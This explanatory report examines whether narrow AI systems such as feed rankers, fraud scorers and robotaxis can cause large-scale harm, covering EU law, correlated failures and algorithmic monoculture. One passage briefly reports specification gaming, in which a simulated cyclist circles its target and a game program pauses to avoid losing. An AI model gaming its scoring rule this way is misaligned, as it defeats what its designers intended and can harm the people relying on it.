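# Can Narrow AI Systems Cause Large-Scale Harm?

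## What a narrow system is, and the two claims in dispute

A narrow AI system is one built for a single task or domain. A general-purpose model, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots, can both draft a contract and debug a program without being rebuilt for each task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment written by more than 100 independent experts, makes the same distinction, using "general-purpose" for systems that can do many kinds of work rather than specialise in one function or field.

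The four narrow systems described here do different jobs, and none could do the work of another. A driver-assistance system uses readings from cameras and other sensors to control steering and braking. A feed-ranking system predicts how likely a person is to click on each post they could see on a social network, and sorts the posts accordingly. A fraud-scoring model uses the details of a payment to score how closely it resembles past fraud, and a clerk or another program decides what to do about a high score. A protein-design model takes a desired shape or function and proposes chains of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, that are likely to have it.

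### Breadth and skill

"Narrow" describes the width of a system's domain, not its skill, and some of the most skilful machines ever built are narrow. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) lists several: Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997; the programs that later surpassed people at Go and at shogi, a Japanese relative of chess; and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence more accurately than the most capable scientists.

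A scheme by the researcher Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues keeps the two properties apart by giving each its own axis. One axis is breadth. The other is performance, which they measure by the share of people a system beats: a "competent" system outperforms half of them, an "expert" one 90%, a "virtuoso" one 99% and a "superhuman" one everybody. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) applies the scheme to AlphaGo, the Go program, and rates it superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, put AlphaGo a rung lower, at virtuoso. Both works call it narrow.)

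Skill is also a poor guide to danger. What a system controls and how many copies of it are running matter at least as much as how good it is. A superhuman chess engine can do little harm because it only chooses moves in a game, but a braking system of ordinary skill, installed in ten million cars, can kill people.

The line between narrow and general systems is less clear than the terms suggest. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised Morris and colleagues for classing systems as only narrow or general, and proposed five levels of generality, the highest being an agent that can do the full range of human cognitive tasks. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a middle category, "broad", to Morris and colleagues' scheme.

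These disagreements change how real systems are classified. *Defining AI Agents* gives image generation and protein structure prediction as examples of narrow tasks, and *Keep the Future Human* (2023) classifies AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as narrow AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts both image generators and AlphaFold 3, a later version, as general-purpose. It includes AlphaFold 3 because a model trained to predict protein structures can be used for other tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact or designing cyclic peptides, which are small ring-shaped chains of amino acids.

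Biological AI models (models trained on data such as protein or genome sequences) are flexible, but all of those jobs lie within molecular biology. A system built for one domain is narrow on the definition given above, however many things it can do there, so this report counts these models as narrow. Anyone who classifies them as not narrow excludes one of the more worrying candidates for mass harm by definition, before looking at any evidence.

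### Two claims that usually travel together

A familiar view of narrow systems combines two claims. The *size claim* is that a narrow system can do only limited harm. The *attribution claim* is that investigators can trace harm from a narrow system back to its developer.

Neither claim entails the other, though people assert them together because damage confined to one product in one place is usually easier to investigate than damage spread over a continent. A single company's mistake could be enormous and still be thoroughly documented, and a trivial mishap could have so many contributors that nobody ever works out what caused it. Combining the answers to the two questions gives four possibilities, each illustrated here with an invented case.

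| | Traceable to the developer | Not traceable to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Small harm** | A parking assistant fails to see low bollards and dents 300 cars. The maker finds the faulty setting and pays for the repairs. | A clinic's appointment software sends a dozen patients to the wrong queue. The vendor, the data supplier and the clinic had all adjusted it, and nobody can tell whose change did it. |
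| **Large-scale harm** | One firm's forecasting model runs power grids on three continents. A bad update blacks them out for a week, at a cost of $200 billion, and the logs show who shipped it. | Hundreds of banks run separate lending models, each sound on its own. The models react to one another's cuts in credit, and the economy loses $300 billion. |

On the familiar view, every narrow system belongs in the top left cell. The size claim is about what *can* happen, so one genuine case in the bottom row would refute it, while finding no such case so far would support it only weakly. The attribution claim could mean that developers are always identifiable or that they usually are. A single failure of tracing would refute the first version. The second depends on how often tracing fails, which a handful of striking cases can't establish.

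The right-hand column also mixes two different situations. In the clinic, nobody can say who caused the harm. If a criminal uses a well-made protein-design model to make a toxin, however, investigators may know that the criminal caused the harm. Both cases count against the attribution claim, under which the harm is attributed to the developer.

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, make a similar division based on accountability. They classify society-scale harms from AI by whether a unified group, such as a company or a military, is identifiable as primarily accountable for creating the technology. Where no such group exists, they speak of "diffusion of responsibility". Where one does, they sort the harm by what the creators expected or intended, from a product whose impact was bigger than anyone foresaw to deliberate weaponisation by criminals or states. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization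 and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, likewise distinguishes between risks from a single AI agent and risks that arise when several interact and the cause cannot be attributed to one of them.

Neither classification is evidence that narrow systems have caused such harm or will. Critch and Russell designed theirs to be exhaustive, so it can include harms that never happen. It does show that the size of a harm and its attribution are separate questions, and the grid relies only on that distinction.

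### How large is large?

"Limited" harm means little without a threshold. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, provides a usable one. It covered 24 AI risks and used the Delphi method, in which panel members give ratings, read the group's anonymous ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk within their expertise, the experts distributed probability across five levels of severity. The top level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms.

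From here on, *large-scale harm* means harm on the order of a million deaths, $100 billion in damage, or comparable damage to a society's institutions. If a fraud-scoring model wrongly froze the accounts of two million people and cost each of them $500, the total would be $1 billion, one hundredth of the financial threshold. That is still a lot of harm, so this report calls lesser harm to many thousands of people *widespread harm*. It also falls in the top row of the grid.

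The exact figures are partly a matter of judgement. The MIT researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it when people testing the survey found that too low. This left a gap in their scale, so a loss of $50 billion falls between "severe" and "catastrophic". The institutional part of the definition is even vaguer, because there is no unit for measuring damage to a democracy. Other authors use different thresholds. Chin uses "catastrophic" for harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. Critch and Russell use a broader definition, counting harm to individuals as "societal-scale" once it is sufficiently widespread, so the frozen bank accounts might well qualify.

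The survey's panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. It put all 24 above 5% even with pragmatic, cost-effective countermeasures.

The survey's 24 categories sort risks mainly by the kind of harm or its source, and almost never by the breadth of the system involved, so these numbers should not be read as estimates for narrow systems. The weapons category, for instance, covers both autonomous weapons and the use of AI to develop cyber weapons, and a general-purpose model could do the latter. The panel also consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters do. The survey is a good source for a definition of large-scale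 harm, but it is weak evidence that narrow systems can cause it.

### Developer, deployer, user

The attribution claim is about the developer, but at least two other parties come between the developer and most harms. The *developer* builds the system, the *deployer* puts it into use, and the *user* operates it. For a fraud-scoring model, the developer may be a software company, the deployer a bank, and the user the clerk who reads the score and blocks the card. The customer whose card is blocked is none of these, and MIT calls such people "affected stakeholders". One organisation can also fill two roles, as when a social network builds the system that ranks its own feed.

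The MIT panel rated how much responsibility each kind of party bears for addressing each risk. It assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies. It judged users and the public to be the most exposed. Developers of specialised systems were a separate category, and MIT's *Priority Risks* gives Aidoc (radiology), Zest AI (credit underwriting) and Uptake (predictive maintenance) as examples.

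This carries over only partly to narrow systems. A fraud-scoring model may have no general-purpose developer anywhere in its history, in which case half of the panel's main answer doesn't apply. The experts were also judging who ought to deal with a risk, which is a different question from who answers for a harm after it has happened. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence, so a regulator could score highly on it without having caused anything.

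The party that causes a harm may not be the one responsible for it, or the one legally liable. Suppose the software company trained its fraud model on records that left out one region of the country, and told the bank so. The bank used the model there anyway, a clerk blocked a payment because of a bad score, and a family lost the house it was buying. The company's omission, the bank's decision and the clerk's action all contributed to the loss. Most people would hold the bank chiefly responsible, since it knew about the defect and used the model anyway. Legal liability depends on the law and the contracts. The software company might have to pay, or the family might get no compensation.

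The weakest version of the attribution claim is therefore that investigators can find the developer's causal contribution to a harm. A stronger version is that the developer deserves the blame, and a third is that the developer will have to pay. Evidence for one version is not automatically evidence for the others. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of research on AI governance, also separates ethical responsibility from legal liability, and warns that without a well-defined framework neither may be assigned to the right party. It recommends deciding who bears each before a system goes into use. In the worst case there is a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

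The AI Incident Database is useful evidence about whom people hold responsible for AI failures, but much weaker evidence about whose work caused them. It is a public collection modelled on the databases that airlines and their regulators use to learn from failures. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports from the database. They accept that it has fallen short of its original mission, but found that it records how developers, deployers, victims and lawmakers behave after something goes wrong, and whom the public expects to respond.

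### Where the evidence has to come from

Most of the current debate about large-scale harm from AI concerns general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers only the most capable of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, also focuses on general-purpose AI and states that "narrow systems such as self-driving cars are therefore out of scope". These are reasonable decisions about what to study, but they do not show that narrow systems are safe.

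As a result, nobody has assembled the evidence on narrow systems in one place. It is scattered among financial regulators, members of public inquiries into benefit systems, social scientists who study online platforms, road-safety investigators, biologists and scholars of war, most of whom do not think of themselves as working on AI risk. They also measure different things. A market regulator reports dollars lost in minutes, a road-safety agency reports deaths per mile, and an inquiry into a welfare scheme may mostly examine who knew what, and when. The boundary between narrow and general systems is also blurring, because general-purpose agents can now operate narrow tools on a person's behalf.

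## The view that harms are limited and traceable to the developer

The familiar view of narrow systems has a real argument behind it. Its supporters seldom set out the whole of it, because each of them needs only a part. Assembled, it has five premises:

1. A narrow system acts only within its domain. A chess program can't drive a car.
2. Its developer specifies its purpose in advance, so people can test whether it works.
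3. It has no aims beyond its task, and so no reason to deceive or resist the people who run it.
4. When it fails, the failure stays local, and somebody can switch it off.
5. A known organisation built it.

The first four points support the claim that harms are limited in size. The fifth supports the claim that they can be traced to the developer. The second also gives this claim some support, because investigators can compare the system's behaviour with its written purpose.

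All five premises could be true and the harms could still be large. A program that balances supply and demand on a national power grid does nothing else, has a clear purpose and has no other aims, but a mistake by it might black out a country. The argument must therefore also assume that narrow domains are low-stakes. The premise that failures stay local comes closest to supplying this assumption, so the claim that harms are limited in size depends on it most.

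### What its supporters claim

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) gives the plainest statement of the claim that harms from narrow AI are limited in size. It compares AI failures with breaches of computer security, where the damage is "unpleasant but tolerable in most cases": somebody loses money or privacy, or perhaps a life. It puts failures of narrow AI at the same "moderate" level. Yampolskiy's main worry was superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because a single failure of one might kill everyone.

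Yampolskiy's reasoning rests mostly on whether people can recover from a failure. After a breach, engineers can repair the system and try again, and a typical breach loses only some of the data. The safeguards on a superintelligence would have to work the first time and every time after that. Yampolskiy did not expect failures of narrow systems to be rare. From a list of failures going back to 1959 he drew a general rule, "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X", and used it to predict that AI doctors would misdiagnose some patients in ways no human doctor would, and that a robot explorer would misjudge the ground on Mars and fall into a crater. He also expected failures to become more frequent and more serious as AI improved. He considered narrow AI acceptable because people survive its failures and learn from them, and he thought it could deliver most of the benefits people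 hope to get from AI.

The case for testing comes from Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), who thought the safety problems of an AI confined to one domain "relatively easy to envisage". Engineers know what a nuclear reactor does, so they can work out what could go wrong inside it, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and make each of those events survivable. Nobody could draw up such a list for an AI that works across thousands of settings, some of which no human has ever met. Its makers would have to check what the system was trying to do, and rely on it to foresee the consequences of its own actions. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky compared the resulting assurance to that of an engineer who promises that his aeroplane's design is very safe but has no idea how it will fly.

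*Groundwork for AGI safety engineering*, a 2014 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, argues that people who own a general system have good reasons to use it in more and more environments. Its developers therefore struggle to specify what it has to do, or to build a test that resembles the environments where it will be used. A narrow system should have less of this problem because it can be used in fewer environments.

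In the 2025 version of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre of the University of California, Santa Cruz, proposed that developers build tools and stop short of AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. He considered systems with only one of those properties the least problematic, such as an auction-bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (capable). Systems with two of the properties are more useful but also more dangerous, in his view, and need major efforts to manage. Narrowness alone therefore doesn't make a system safe for Aguirre, because a system that does just one thing still belongs in the riskier group if it is both highly autonomous and highly capable.

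In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he also acknowledged that the tools are not inherently safe, only not inherently *unsafe*, and compared them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger. He called them manageable "probably, in principle". The risks he listed include easier access to the skills needed for chemical weapons, mass impersonation, widespread job losses, and attention-capturing feeds, which he thought society had so far failed to control. Some of those risks come mainly from general-purpose tools, such as chatbots without much autonomy, but the feeds are narrow systems.

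Biologists have had a similar debate. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, reported in September that some experts see the future in systems built for a specific research purpose, like AlphaFold, rather than in agents that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. These experts objected to autonomy, which makes a system's behaviour harder to anticipate. The article also describes a warning from researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford and other universities that people could misuse current biological models, and that developers often release new ones without basic safety assessments. Someone can therefore prefer AlphaFold to an agent and still worry seriously about models of AlphaFold's general type.

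Nearly all of these writers claim that narrow systems are *safer than* general ones, which is weaker than the size claim and much easier to defend. The disaster Yampolskiy had in mind would kill everybody, about eight billion people. A failure eight thousand times smaller would still kill a million, enough to count as large-scale harm. So narrow AI could be thousands of times safer than superintelligence and the size claim could still be false.

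Yampolskiy did go beyond comparison and rate narrow failures as moderate "in most cases." But that phrase describes typical failures, while the claim that harms are limited in size is about the worst ones. Similarly, the fact that most earthquakes do no damage doesn't show that the damage they can do is limited.

### The view in law

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have adopted parts of this view. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for, and has separate rules for general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026.

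The EU AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" most clearly reflects the view that harms from narrow systems are limited. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, describes systemic risk as specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general-purpose AI obligations* gives the rest of the definition, which covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's developer to the companies that build on it. Because the definition covers only general-purpose models, a narrow system can't pose a systemic risk in this sense, however much damage it does.

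The main test for whether a general-purpose model belongs in the category is how much computation its training used. Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A supercomputer performing a billion billion operations per second would need almost four months to do that many. The 2026 amendments did not change this threshold. The Commission can also designate a model using other criteria.

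That number is a rough guide to a model's abilities, but a poor measure of how many people a system affects. A credit-scoring model might need a tiny fraction of that computing power and still decide who gets a mortgage across a whole country. Using more computing power would not bring a narrow model into the category either. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's guidelines exclude models limited to tasks such as transcribing speech or sharpening images from the general-purpose rules, even if they meet the guidelines' own computing threshold. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) gives weather modelling as another likely exclusion, and criticises the guidelines for leaving "significant generality" undefined. Without a definition, people could dispute whether the general-purpose rules cover large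 biological models.

The Act also lists sensitive uses of AI, including hiring, credit and policing, and normally treats a system built for one of them as high-risk, which gives its developer extra duties. The European Commission's *Article 6* exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Four kinds of system qualify. One is a system intended for "a narrow procedural task", such as Freshfields' example of turning unstructured data into structured data. The others are tools that improve work a person has already finished, tools that spot departures from past decisions without replacing human review, and tools that do preparatory work for an assessment.

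"Narrow" means something different here than in the rest of the debate. The exemption depends on how little a system influences a decision. Software that ranks job applicants does only one kind of task, but it isn't exempt, because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Developers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they have to document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendments kept both duties and shortened the registration form.

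The Act therefore regulates many narrow systems, some of them strictly. The table shows how the amended Act treats different systems. The amendments postponed the high-risk rules by a year or more because the technical standards were late.

| Treatment under the Act | Example of a narrow system | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | An app built to make realistic nude images of real people without their consent | 2 December 2026 |
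| High-risk because of its use | Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk as part of a regulated product | A safety component of a medical device that needs outside certification | 2 August 2028 |
| Exempt from the high-risk rules | A tool that copies details from application forms into a spreadsheet | 2 December 2027 |
| "Systemic risk" | None: the category covers only general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

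Some critics think the Act is too strict with these systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complained of overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk AI, and called the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real".

One passage in the amending regulation is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the harms are limited in size. It gives the Commission direct supervision of AI systems embedded in very large online platforms and search engines, partly because those services could cause "complex and large societal harms". The passage concerns whole platforms, whose AI now includes chatbots as well as feed-ranking systems, and it reflects a legislature's opinion rather than measured harm. Still, the EU did not assume that all other risks were small when it reserved the term "systemic risk" for general-purpose models.

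California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place duties only on developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models. A company that makes only hiring software has no duties under either law, however many employers use its product, although older laws against discrimination still apply to it.

Regulators of medicines, aircraft, banks and cars were already responsible for many narrow systems before anyone wrote an AI law, whereas general-purpose models had no regulator of their own. This explains much of the pattern in these laws, so they should not be read as findings about how much harm narrow systems do. A legislator who thought an autopilot far more dangerous than a chatbot could reasonably leave the autopilot to the aviation authority and write a new law for the chatbot.

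### How well the premises hold

Almost by definition, a narrow system acts only within its domain. This limits the jobs it can do, but not what happens afterwards, which depends on who or what acts on the result.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of failures includes a 1983 case in which a Soviet early-warning system, whose only job was to detect missile launches, reported an American nuclear attack that was not happening. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, and nobody died. The system had stayed within its domain and produced the kind of output it was built to produce, but at the wrong time, and the result could have been a nuclear war. Because this was a near miss, it is evidence of what a narrow failure might lead to, not of harm done. It is also debatable whether 1980s warning software counts as AI. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that on the most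 extreme reading of the term, any program with an "if statement" would count.

The premise about testing is partly right, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who give the best argument for it, also explain its limits. Deep Blue's programmers could not list its moves in advance because there are too many chess positions. And if they had entered what they considered a good move for each position, the program would have played no better than they did. They had to give up predicting individual moves and settle for well-founded confidence that the moves would tend to win. They could have that confidence because the rules of chess define winning exactly, but no rules define a good lending decision or a good social media feed so precisely.

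"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence" opens with an invented example of a bank that uses software to assess mortgage applications. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that this is impossible because the software never sees an applicant's race. Yet the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten equally qualified people apply, the software accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. The cause may be that it uses applicants' addresses, which can reveal whether they have lived in poor areas. The example identifies a real weakness in the view that harms are limited and traceable to the developer. The software meets its specification, so a test of that specification would find nothing wrong. The test with ten applicants reveals the problem because somebody thought to compare outcomes by race.

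Yampolskiy's point about second chances has the same weakness. Engineers can learn only from failures that somebody notices. A crashed car is hard to miss, but a family refused a mortgage may never find out that a similar family got one.

The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* explains that EU law also starts from the purpose the developer specified. But the amended Act does not rely on purpose alone. Software used only for convenience or efficiency normally doesn't count as a safety component of a product, but it does if its failure would endanger health or safety. Sometimes the specified purpose is itself harmful. An app built to make fake nude images of real people could pass every test its developer set, and the EU banned such apps because they do harm when they work as intended.

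Testing also requires agreement on what to test. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) reports that Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines for standards on high-risk AI and had published only one, on quality management. The others may well arrive before the rules apply, but for now most developers of narrow high-risk systems have no official European standard to test against.

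The premise about aims is the strongest of the five. A fraud-scoring model, for example, has no plans for the bank that uses it. If narrow systems have no aims beyond their tasks, they will not hide their intentions or fight attempts to shut them down, which rules out the kind of disaster that most worried Yampolskiy, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But a system with no further aims may still have learned a slightly different task from the one its designers meant. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker mention a program that was supposed to ride a simulated bicycle to a target and circled it instead, and another that paused a game to avoid losing. Each did what its scoring rule rewarded. Those mistakes hurt nobody, but the same kind of mistake in a deployed system could do damage without any hidden aim. Aguirre's worry about feeds is similar, since a feed-ranking system can capture people's attention in ways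 that harm them because capturing attention is its task.

The evidence gives the least support to the claim that failures stay local. Most entries in Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list fit it well enough, such as the phone assistant that responded to "call me an ambulance" by addressing its user as Ambulance. Others were deadly but still local, including a factory robot that killed a man in 2015. But the list also includes the stock market crash of 2010, which they describe as a trillion-dollar event caused by trading software. Even if most of that money was never really lost, an event that moved an entire market doesn't fit well in a category called moderate. The list also leaves out failures caused by hacking or other deliberate acts, so the rating doesn't show how much harm someone could cause by misusing a narrow system on purpose.

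A defender of this view can accept that some failures would spread and still expect society to cope. If a single AI system managed the electricity grid or a large part of the internet, one bug could do enormous damage. But that danger is easy to foresee, and people already doubt AI's reliability, so engineers and regulators will probably insist on backups and manual controls, as they do for other critical equipment.

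This expectation is reasonable, and it is probably the best defence of the size claim. But it depends on how institutions behave rather than on any property of narrow systems, so it is only as reliable as those institutions. It works best for obvious hazards with a clear owner, such as a grid controller, and less well where the danger comes from many products that nobody oversees together. It also applies mainly to accidents. Distrust may fade too, since a control room is likely to have fewer staff after a system has performed perfectly for eight years than it had at the start.

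The off switch is not always safe to use. Turning off a chess program only loses someone a game, but turning off a grid controller in a hurry might cause the blackout its operators feared. People also have to be willing to use the switch. Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an official who will be blamed if she overrides an AI system and things go badly, but who can blame the system for a bad outcome if she leaves its decision alone. They offer no data on how often officials behave this way, but the incentive is easy to recognise, and it weakens the safeguard just when the right decision is hard.

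The remaining premise is that a known organisation built the system. This is usually true of commercial products, and the AI Act makes it easier to check, because even developers who claim the exemption for a narrow procedural task must register and show the authorities their reasoning on request. This is good support for the weakest version of the attribution claim, which is that investigators can find the developer's contribution to a harm.

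People can know who built an AI system without knowing why it failed. In the mortgage case, the bank knows who sold it the software, but the cause of the discrimination may still be hard to find. If the software uses a decision tree, a series of explicit yes-or-no questions, Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect that an auditor could read the tree and find the question about addresses. If it uses a complicated neural network, they think it may be nearly impossible to discover why, or even how, it is sorting applicants by race. They also ask who takes the blame when an AI system fails at its task. They note that modern bureaucracies already spread responsibility so widely that no one person can be held to account, and suggest that an apparently impartial machine could make blame even easier to avoid.

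EU law sometimes moves responsibility away from the original developer. Suppose a company buys a harmless document-sorting tool and turns it into a system for screening job applicants. Under the amended Act, that company becomes the provider and takes on a provider's duties, and the firm that wrote the tool no longer counts as one. The firm must still supply documentation and disclose known faults, unless it had clearly specified that the tool was not to be turned into a high-risk system. Even if an investigator can easily identify the original developer, the courts would still have to decide under product liability law whether it owes the rejected applicants anything.

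## The view that harms from many deployments add up

Critics of the familiar view can accept that most failures of narrow systems are small, but they don't think it follows that the total harm is small. A company that builds a narrow system usually sells or runs many copies of it, so the harm one copy does may be repeated in thousands of places.

Harm can build up by addition, by correlated failure or by interaction. Addition happens when many deployments each do a little harm independently, and the harms sum. Critch and Russell give the example of lead in food. Nobody notices the lead in a single meal, but over the years it can damage people's mental health, and if enough people eat it, the institutions that rely on them suffer too.

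In a *correlated failure*, many deployments fail at once because they share a component, a model or a blind spot. In an *interaction*, every system may be working as designed, and the harm comes from the combination. Critch and Russell imagine a bot that persuades someone to spend a lunch break in Central Park. One person gets a relaxing walk, but if a million copies persuade a million people to go at the same time, the park is too crowded for anyone to relax.

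### A worked example

Suppose 10,000 companies each run a narrow system with a 1% chance of failing badly in any year, and each failure costs $10 million. On average, 100 systems fail per year. The total loss in a bad year depends on whether the failures are independent.

| | Independent failures | One shared faulty component |
|---|---|---|
| Average per year | 100 failures | 100 failures |
| Ordinary year | 90 to 110 failures | No failures |
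| Worst year in a hundred | About 125 failures, costing $1.25 billion | 10,000 failures, costing $100 billion |

If the failures are independent, the number each year typically varies by about 10 either way (the standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99). The total loss stays near $1 billion a year, which is widespread harm but would take a century to reach $100 billion. If all the systems share one faulty component, there is a 99% chance that none fails and a 1% chance that they all do. The average loss is the same, but a year in which they all fail would bring about $100 billion in losses, enough to count as large-scale harm. An insurer could pay for 100 failures a year out of premiums, but probably not for 10,000 at once.

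The shared component would also look safer. Over 20 years, it would have an 82% chance of never failing, while the independent systems would fail about 2,000 times. A clean record is therefore weak evidence for the size claim when many deployments depend on the same component.

Real systems usually share some parts and not others, but even a weak correlation between their failures can make the total number of failures much more variable. If *n* systems each fail with probability *p*, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*, the variance in the number of failures is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]. With 10,000 systems that each have a 0.01 probability of failing, a correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 10 to about 100. Investigators comparing two of these systems would barely notice that they tended to fail together.

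No similar formula exists for harm that arises when systems interact. A regulator who knew the exact failure rate of every system would still not know how much harm they could do together, because they may cause harm without any of them failing.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, operated hundreds of cars in the city. Fortune (2025) described videos of some cars stopping short of dark traffic lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopping in the middle of junctions while drivers swerved around them. Waymo paused its service.

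According to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car occasionally requests a confirmation check before choosing what to do. Waymo said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals during the outage.

A robotaxi that pauses for a check briefly holds up one junction, but a blackout gives every robotaxi in the area a reason to request one at the same time. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout it covered also knocked out mobile networks, and identified lost contact with remote staff as a safety risk. It warned that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of robotaxis stuck in the streets.

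This was a correlated failure, although a mild one. The cars ran the same software and met the same unusual conditions on the same day, and a test of one car at one dark junction would probably have gone well. The reported harm was blocked traffic, which is far below $100 billion in damage. Fortune could not establish how many cars were on the road.

The case also supports the attribution claim. The cars were easy to identify as Waymo's, and within three days the company had explained the failure and promised to update the whole fleet. Failures that share a cause can be easier to trace than scattered ones, because investigators have only one cause to find.

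### When everyone uses the same algorithm

The best-developed research on shared systems is on *algorithmic monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every farmer plants the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a sudden shock like a crop disease.

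In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiters or a vendor, whose ranking is more accurate but identical for every customer. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. Under two conditions, there is always some level of vendor accuracy, higher than the recruiters', at which both firms choose the vendor but hire worse people, on average, than if both had used their own recruiters.

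If a vendor is only as accurate as the recruiters, a firm whose rival uses the vendor does better with its own recruiters. Their fresh ranking may correct the vendor's mistakes, while the vendor's second choice comes from the same flawed list. (This relies on the first condition, that when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either is better on average than the runner-up.) If the vendor were nearly perfect, the firm would do better to use it. Between these two levels of accuracy is a tipping point, where the firm does equally well either way.

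At that point the firm could go back to its recruiters without being worse off. If its rival went back too, the firm would gain, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind (the second condition). Both firms would therefore be better off if both used recruiters. But if the vendor is slightly more accurate than the tipping point, each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, so neither goes back.

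This is a clear example of harm from interaction, because nothing malfunctions and no one makes a foolish decision, but the harm is probably modest. Raghavan himself has since argued, with Hedden, that critics exaggerate the dangers of monoculture (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that the 2021 result shows only a small loss of quality, and only under particular conditions. They also cite later work by Kleinberg and colleagues showing that when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the best achievable result is at most twice as good as the one they reach. Losing half the value would be serious, but Hedden and Raghavan expect a much smaller loss outside pathological cases.

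Two other studies of hiring reach similar conclusions. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the markets it models, but leaves open whether this holds in other models. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, find that results can improve drastically when firms respond strategically to a shared ranking instead of simply following it.

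### People whom every system fails

Average error rates can hide what happens to particular people. If three employers consider the same ten good applicants and each wrongly rejects two, each employer has an error rate of 20%. Two people get no job offers if all three employers reject the same pair, but everyone gets an offer if each employer rejects a different pair. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to explain *systemic failure*, in which every available system fails the same person.

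Some markets are concentrated enough to make this a practical worry. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023) reported in *Algorithmic Pluralism* that more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used the same résumé-screening service, as did eight of the ten largest federal agencies. Employers using the same service may still reach different decisions, because the vendor may customise its software and recruiters may overrule it.

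*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes measuring the problem by dividing the observed rate of systemic failure, in which every system fails the same person, by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. For example, three systems that each fail 20% of people would all fail the same 0.8% if their failures were independent. If all three actually failed the same 8%, the score would be 10.

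They then tested whether shared components raise the score. In experiments on three datasets used in fairness research, training systems on the same data reliably raised it. To their surprise, building systems on the same foundation model (a general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects, which depended heavily on how the model was adapted. A shared component is therefore a reason to look for correlated failure, but not a guarantee of it.

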